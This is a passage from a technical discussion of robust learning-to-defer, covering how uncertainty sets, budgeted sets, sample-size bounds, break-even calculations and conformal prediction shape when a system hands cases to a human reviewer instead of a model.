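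Suppose the reviewer is equally likely to be A or B, and the system updates these probabilities after each answer. At first it defers everything, like the maximin rule. After two correct answers on group 1, the probability of A is 65%, and the system starts deferring only group 1. But B would also get both cases right 49% of the time, and the team would then score 75%. A more cautious designer could keep both reviewers in the uncertainty set until one of them has a probability of at least 95%. That takes ten correct answers in a row on group 1 instead of two, and the team keeps its guarantee in the meantime, apart from the remaining 5% risk.

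Suppose reviewer A has answered 200 group 1 cases, 190 of them correctly, and reviewer B then takes over without notice. A system that assumes the reviewer never changes needs about 120 more deferred cases, on average, before it stops treating B as A. Until then the team scores 75%, while the maximin rule for the list would score 82.5% throughout. The delay grows with the length of A's record. If the system knows who is on duty, it can start a new estimate when B takes over, so a reliable rota may help more than a better algorithm.

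When the system doesn't know whether a reviewer's accuracy has changed, it can discount old results or restart its estimate whenever a detector finds a change. Both methods waste useful data if nothing has changed. Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues (2026), in *A Query Is Not a Commitment*, compared such methods on four streams of numerical forecasts with several experts. The two methods with change detectors had higher costs on every stream than two similar methods that kept all their data. On two of the streams, the experts were unchanging prediction models, so there was little change to detect.

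The same paper's own method keeps a separate history for each expert, retains it for when the expert returns, and starts newcomers from a shared model. It had the lowest cost on all four streams. However, it also corrects the experts' answers before using them, which the other methods do not, and it receives the true outcome after every case.

A worst-case rule needs no outcomes during deployment, so delays cannot affect it. For EDA-L2D, delivering outcomes only every ten steps cut the value of feedback for worker 454 from 0.36 to 0.15 points, while reversing 30% of outcomes at random cut it to 0.27. In cancer screening, a missed case may be discovered only months after the session ends. In that situation, the realistic version of EDA-L2D is the one without feedback, which can use only the timetable from training.

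When outcomes are available only for deferred cases, a system that stops deferring because the reviewer seems to have become unreliable can't detect a recovery. Mou and colleagues suggest deferring occasionally to gather feedback. A maximin rule that never defers can't detect a recovery either, but its guarantee still holds as long as the reviewer and the model stay within the assumed bounds.

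## How the choice of uncertainty set gives up tailored gains

Under the expected conditions, a robust rule usually has lower team accuracy than a rule tailored to the expected reviewer. This loss, called the price of robustness, depends on what the designer puts in the uncertainty set and on what the rule does when it doesn't trust one of the parties.

| Case | Whose performance is in doubt | What the set contains | What the rule falls back on | Price under expected conditions |
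|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-case accuracy, box set | Reviewer | An interval for each group | The model | 7.5 points (reviewers A and B) |
| Worst-case accuracy, list | Reviewer | Two error profiles | Deferring everything | 5 points (same example) |
| Worst-case regret | Reviewer | Accuracies from 60% to 90% | A random split | 6.7 points (reviewer at 90%) |
| Unrecorded information | Algorithm | Weights that Γ permits | The reviewers | 0.1 in average risk (toy population) |
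| Combined judgments | AI | Covariances with the truth above a minimum | The person alone | 0.28 in squared error (worked example) |
| Perturbed inputs | Router | Slightly altered inputs | One decision-maker for all nearby inputs | 1.6 to 7.1 points (image classification) |
| Tracking over time | Reviewer | No fixed set | The pattern learned in training | Not measured |

The gains given up for perturbed inputs come from experiments, while the others come from worked examples and would change with the figures used. Tracking has no fixed uncertainty set, so it gives up no gains in this way. In the example for combined judgments, the person assumes that the AI's covariance with the truth is at least 0.3. If it is actually 0.8, the cautious blend that Byun and Wilder recommend has a squared error of 0.39, while the best combination of the same two estimates would have 0.11.

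Gao and Yin tested an overstated Γ on loan applications and stroke patients, each with three simulated decision-makers. Two had almost no hidden information (Γ of about 1.1) and one had more (about 2.7). Setting Γ to 2.7 for all three lowered the system's performance, but it still beat the baseline, a policy that never treats anyone. A comparison with the human decision-makers would be stronger evidence.

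### Caution can mean less human review or more

When the designer is uncertain about the reviewer's performance, the rule sends more cases to the model, and vice versa. It favours whichever one's performance the designer treats as known.

Suppose the best estimates of accuracy are 80% for the model and 85% for the reviewer, and either could be off by ten points. Two designers who apply the same cautious principle can then arrive at opposite rules. One who allows only for errors about the reviewer compares the reviewer's 75% with the model's 80% and never defers, so the system has no human review. One who allows only for errors about the model compares 85% with 70% and always defers. If the uncertainty set includes both kinds of error, the comparison is 75% with 70%, and the rule defers.

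A hospital therefore can't tell from the word "cautious" how much human oversight a system will have. Mou and colleagues warn that a system that rates its expert as unreliable takes over more cases, which reduces oversight if the model itself is wrong. They recommend that experts remain able to override the system.

### How many labelled cases a narrow set needs

An interval for the reviewer's accuracy gets narrower as labelled cases accumulate. Hoeffding's inequality gives a simple lower bound. If the reviewer answered a share $\hat h$ of $n$ independent cases correctly, then with probability at least $1-\alpha$ the true accuracy is no lower than

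$$\hat h-\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\alpha)}{2n}}.$$

The box rule defers a group once this bound exceeds the model's accuracy $a$, which requires

$$n>\frac{\ln(1/\alpha)}{2(\hat h-a)^2}.$$

If a reviewer's measured accuracy in a group is 88% and the model's accuracy is 80%, a rule that uses a 95% bound needs 235 labelled cases from that group before it defers to the reviewer. Until then, the model decides the group's cases, and accuracy in the group is eight percentage points lower than it would be with the reviewer, if the 88% estimate is right.

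If there are ten groups and all ten bounds must hold at once, limiting each bound's chance of failure to 0.5% keeps the chance that any of them fails to at most 5%. This raises the requirement to 414 cases per group, or 4,140 in total.

| Reviewer's measured lead over the model | Cases for one group | Cases per group if ten bounds must hold |
|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 3,745 | 6,623 |
| 4 points | 937 | 1,656 |
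| 8 points | 235 | 414 |
| 16 points | 59 | 104 |

Halving the reviewer's lead over the model quadruples the number of cases a robust rule needs before it defers. The number of groups affects each bound only logarithmically, but every added group needs its own cases. Finer groups let a tailored rule exploit more of the differences between the reviewer and the model, but they may leave a robust rule with too few cases in any group to defer.

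These numbers are higher than they need to be, because Hoeffding's inequality holds for any outcome between 0 and 1 and doesn't account for right-or-wrong answers varying less when accuracy is high. With an exact binomial calculation, 88 correct answers out of 100 are enough to show at the 95% level that the reviewer is better than 80%. For ten groups, 176 out of 200 in each group are enough. A better bound can thus halve the number of answers needed without weakening the guarantee.

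Even the lower numbers are hard to reach for rare conditions. The 41,469 Dutch mammography exams included 366 known cancers. By Hoeffding's bound, that would be enough to establish an eight-point lead on all cancers together, but establishing it on two types of cancer separately would take 289 of each.

### Budgeted sets

A box set lets the reviewer be at their worst on every group at once. The operations researchers Dimitris Bertsimas and Melvyn Sim introduced budgeted uncertainty sets in 2003 and 2004 to exclude such extremes. Adapted to deferral, the reviewer's accuracy on group $g$ is

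$$h_g=\bar h_g-d_g\delta_g,\qquad 0\le\delta_g\le1,\qquad \sum_g\delta_g\le k,$$

where $\bar h_g$ is the expected accuracy and $d_g$ the largest possible drop. The budget $k$ limits how many groups can suffer their full drop together. With $k=0$ the designer trusts the estimates completely, and with $k$ equal to the number of groups the set is a box.

Suppose the cases fall into five groups of equal size. In each group, the model is right on 80% of cases, and the reviewer is normally right on 90% but at worst on 70%. If a rule defers every case, team accuracy falls by four percentage points for each group in which the reviewer's accuracy drops to 70%.

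| Bad groups guarded against | Worst case if everything is deferred | Best guarantee | Price if the reviewer is as expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 90% | 0 |
| 1 | 86% | 86% | 0 |
| 2 | 82% | 82% | 0 |
| 3 | 78% | 80% | 10 points |
| 4 | 74% | 80% | 10 points |
| 5 (box set) | 70% | 80% | 10 points |

A robust rule that guards against one or two bad groups defers everything, just as the tailored rule does, so it gives up none of the gain. Guarding against three means never deferring, which loses all ten points. Deferring only some of the groups does not help, because the bad groups would then make up a larger share of the deferred cases.

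With $G$ equal groups, expected accuracy $\bar h$, worst accuracy $l$ and model accuracy $a$, deferring everything has the best guarantee as long as

$$\frac kG<\frac{\bar h-a}{\bar h-l}.$$

Here the right-hand side is one half, and increasing the budget beyond that threshold has no effect. *Effective Budget of Uncertainty for Classes of Robust Optimization* (2019) shows that other robust problems have such thresholds.

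The budget can also describe reviewers A and B, who are each right on 95% of one group and 70% of the other. If the expected accuracy is 95% on both groups, the largest drop is 25 points and $k=1$, then the worst members of the set are A, B and mixtures of the two. The maximin rule is again to defer everything, with a guarantee of 82.5%. Unlike the box, the budget excludes a reviewer who is right on only 70% of both groups.

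Whether a small budget is safe depends on whether bad groups occur together. If each of the five groups has a 10% chance of being bad, independently of the others, three or more are bad less than 1% of the time, and a budget of two is nearly always enough. But if exhaustion makes the reviewer bad at all five groups 10% of the time, the same budget fails 10% of the time, and when it fails, the team is right on only 70% of cases. The reviewer's accuracy on each group is the same in both situations, so data on single groups cannot distinguish them. The designer needs records of how a reviewer's results on different groups vary together from one shift to the next.

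Choosing the budget from such records is an unsolved problem in general. Fairbrother, Goerigk and Zeng (2026), in *Constructing Data-Driven Budgeted Uncertainty Sets for Robust Optimization*, write that after more than 20 years of research it is still largely unknown how to do this in a principled way. Their own method starts from a list of observed scenarios and looks for the budgeted set that fits the list best, using two numbers:

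- $\alpha$ is the smallest factor by which the costs in the list must grow so that some mixture of its scenarios is at least as bad as any scenario in the budgeted set.
- $\beta$ is the smallest factor by which the costs in the budgeted set must grow so that it covers every scenario in the list.

A decision that is optimal for the budgeted set then has a worst-case loss on the original list of at most $\alpha\beta$ times the lowest possible. For reviewers A and B, both factors are 1, so the decision is also optimal for the original list. In an illustration by Fairbrother and colleagues, the factors are 1.18 and 1.32, so the worst-case loss could be 56% above the minimum. That bound would be far too loose for deferral, because the lowest worst-case error for A and B is 17.5%, and 1.56 times this is about 27%, which is worse than the model's 20% error.

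Fairbrother and colleagues prove that $\alpha$ is NP-hard to compute, but their heuristics quickly found sets with guarantees close to the optimum. They replace a list mainly because lists make many problems hard to solve. This reason is weaker for deferral, because a designer with a good list of error profiles can use it directly in a linear program if the rule may split groups at random.

### Break-even points

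A designer who can estimate how often bad conditions occur can calculate whether the price is worth paying on average. Let $c$ be the accuracy that the robust rule gives up in expected conditions and $g$ the accuracy it gains in bad ones. The robust rule has the higher average once the share of bad conditions exceeds

$$q^*=\frac{c}{c+g}.$$

Applying the formula to reviewers A and B confirms that the rule tailored to A beats the maximin rule for the list on average if A's probability exceeds 0.6. It beats the maximin rule for the box if A's probability exceeds 0.4, so the robust rule is harder to justify when the set is wider.

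In the example with five groups, deferring everything gives higher average accuracy than never deferring as long as the average number of bad groups is below 2.5. It does not matter whether the bad groups occur together or separately, because average accuracy depends only on their average number. A designer who refuses to defer because three groups might fail together must therefore care about the bad shifts themselves, not just the long-run average.

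The same calculation applies to the defences against perturbed inputs. The table gives the share of inputs that must be under untargeted attack before the protected system is more accurate on average. The first row uses the results for SARD by Montreuil and colleagues, and the other two use those for RERM-C.

| Data | Price on unaltered inputs | Gain under untargeted attack | Break-even share of attacked inputs |
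|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 5.8 points | 32.6 points | 15% |
| CIFAR-10 | 7.1 points | 24.5 points | 22% |
| DermaMNIST | 1.6 points | 40.3 points | 4% |

On CIFAR-100, a third option is to use the model alone, without deferral. It is right on 61.0% of photographs with or without attacks, so its average accuracy is higher than SARD's once more than about 35% of inputs are under attack. SARD is the best of the three systems only when between 15% and about 35% of inputs are under attack. Below that range, the ordinary router is better.

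Few organisations expect attackers to alter 15% of their inputs, so for most of them the CIFAR-100 and CIFAR-10 figures are a reason not to use these defences. A defence is easier to justify at the 4% for DermaMNIST. However, an attack rate is unstable, unlike the share of blurred X-rays, because attackers may choose a system for its lack of protection. They may also alter only the few inputs where an error is most valuable to them, and an average over all inputs gives such errors no extra weight.

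A break-even point also reintroduces the probabilities that worst-case rules were meant to avoid, but it requires less information than a full prior. The designer needs to know only whether A covers more or less than 60% of shifts, not the exact figure of 73%. If the plausible range lies entirely on one side of 60%, the average determines the choice. If the range includes 60%, the two rules have similar averages near that point, so the designer can choose the one with the better worst case and lose little on average.

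### Conformal prediction for the router

The methods so far represent the designer's uncertainty about a reviewer's general accuracy. *Learning to Defer with an Uncertain Rejector via Conformal Prediction* (Fang and Nalisnick, 2026) instead represents the router's uncertainty about each case. Its router outputs a set or an interval rather than a plain "defer" or "don't defer".

Conformal prediction builds such sets from past cases with known outcomes. Bary, Macq and Petit (2025), in *No Need for Learning to Defer?*, describe the standard procedure. Applied to a router that predicts whether the reviewer will be right, it could work as follows:

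1. Collect calibration cases that the router did not train on, and record whether the reviewer was right on each.
2. Score each case by how unexpected its outcome was. If the router gave a 70% chance to what actually happened, the score is 0.30.
3. Choose a threshold that covers the desired share of scores. For a 90% guarantee with 99 calibration cases, this is the 90th smallest score.
4. For a new case, put every outcome whose score is no higher than the threshold into the set.

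Suppose the threshold is 0.65, so an outcome enters the set if the router gives it a chance of at least 35%. If the router gives the reviewer a 90% chance of being right, the set contains only "right". If it gives a 60% chance, the set contains both "right" and "wrong", and the system can treat the correct routing as unknown. Over all new cases, the set contains the true outcome at least 90% of the time.

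Fang and Nalisnick report that this leads to safer decisions on tasks from image classification to hate speech detection. In an earlier workshop version, they evaluated two ways to use the sets on CIFAR-10 and found improvements over the ordinary method. One is abstention, in which the system gives no answer on some cases, and the other is consensus, which relies on agreement between the parties.

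Both approaches leave some cases unanswered, which team accuracy does not show. Suppose a yes-or-no question goes to a model that is right 80% of the time and a reviewer who is right 88% of the time, and their errors are independent. They agree on about 73% of cases and are right on 97% of those. The other 27% still need an answer from someone else, so the 97% is not comparable with the accuracy of a system that has to answer every case.

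The guarantee assumes exchangeability, meaning that the joint probabilities of the calibration cases and the new cases do not depend on their order. In practice, deployment has to resemble calibration. A new or tired reviewer, a change in the mix of patients, or an attacker who alters inputs can break this assumption. Conformal prediction therefore protects against a badly fitted router but not against the changes that many of the uncertainty sets above are meant to cover.

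The guarantee is also an average over all cases. In the X-ray example, 10% of films are blurred. The sets could contain the true outcome for 95% of the other films and only 45% of the blurred ones, and the overall rate would still be 90%. Calibrating each group separately solves this, but again requires enough labelled cases in every group.

More calibration data also narrows an interval for the reviewer's accuracy, but it may not shrink a conformal set. If the reviewer is right on exactly 60% of a certain kind of film, the interval shrinks towards 60%. The conformal set may still contain both outcomes however many calibration cases there are, because nobody can predict whether the reviewer will be right on the next film. If the model is right on 50% of these films, the correct decision is clearly to defer. A conformal router that abstains whenever the set contains both outcomes would ignore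 the known difference in accuracy.

Other work uses conformal prediction to choose among experts. *Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts* (Verma, Barrejon and Nalisnick, 2023) used it to select which experts to consult. Bary and colleagues apply it to the model's labels. If the resulting set contains a single label, the system accepts it. If the set contains, say, two diagnoses, the case goes to the expert with the best record of telling those two apart.

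This takes few labels. For skin images with seven diagnoses, Bary and colleagues used 140 labelled answers per expert to estimate the experts' strengths and another 700 to tune the system, while the learned methods used 8,000 per expert. With two of the three models they tested, their system was more accurate than every learned method in the comparison.

If the 140 answers are spread evenly, an expert's record on two diagnoses contains at most 40 cases, and the Hoeffding margin is about 19 points. That margin can be small enough to pick a good expert from the nine simulated ones, whose accuracies ranged from 14% to 80%, but it is rarely small enough to guarantee that the chosen expert is better than the model. The method doesn't check whether the expert is better, because it defers whenever the model's set has more than one label.

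### Who should choose the set, and on what evidence

Whoever chooses the uncertainty set also decides, in effect, how much work goes to humans. A supplier who doubts the reviewers can justify more automation, and a department that doubts the algorithm can justify more staff. Both can present their choice as cautious, so it matters who chooses and what evidence they must give.

One view is that data should determine the uncertainty set as far as possible. Fairbrother and colleagues object that the usual theory takes the bounds and the budget as known. Their method derives both from observed scenarios, without anyone's judgment, but its guarantee applies only to those scenarios. If the records cover ten radiologists and an eleventh is worse than all of them, the guarantee does not apply to the eleventh.

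Data alone cannot determine some quantities, such as Γ. Gao and Yin accept both domain knowledge and estimates from data as a basis for choosing it. Byun and Wilder also start from what the decision-maker is willing to believe about the AI. In their framework, a decision-maker with a prior can combine judgment with data by updating the prior on the available outcomes and then guarding against the remaining range of plausible beliefs.

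Sturt would give the decision-maker a menu of policies, each with its guarantee curve, and let them choose after seeing the consequences, without first having to state such beliefs as numbers. This makes the trade-off visible, but it also lets people pick the bound that leads to the policy they wanted from the start.

Sturt also proves when it can help to believe that even the best policy could not do very well. If the worst case for each policy is a convex problem, the most this belief can add to the guarantee is the difference between the game's value when nature moves first and its value when the designer moves first. In deferral with random splits and a convex uncertainty set, this difference is zero by the minimax theorem, so knowing that no rule could exceed 85% accuracy, for example, would not raise the guarantee. A lower limit on the reviewer's overall accuracy can raise it, so it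 is more useful to ask people who know the reviewer for that limit.

The records that narrow an uncertainty set also document each reviewer's mistakes. Mou and colleagues warn that employers could use these records to monitor individual workers, and argue for restricting their use to the deferral decision. That restriction may make it harder for outsiders to check whether the chosen set fits the evidence.

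The parties can avoid much of the disagreement by first calculating the budgets at which the rule changes. In the example with five groups, budgets of one and two give the same rule, as do budgets of three and five. They only have to settle whether the reviewer could be bad at three or more groups in the same period. A head of department can judge that more easily than a value for $k$, and records of how each reviewer's results vary from shift to shift provide direct evidence.
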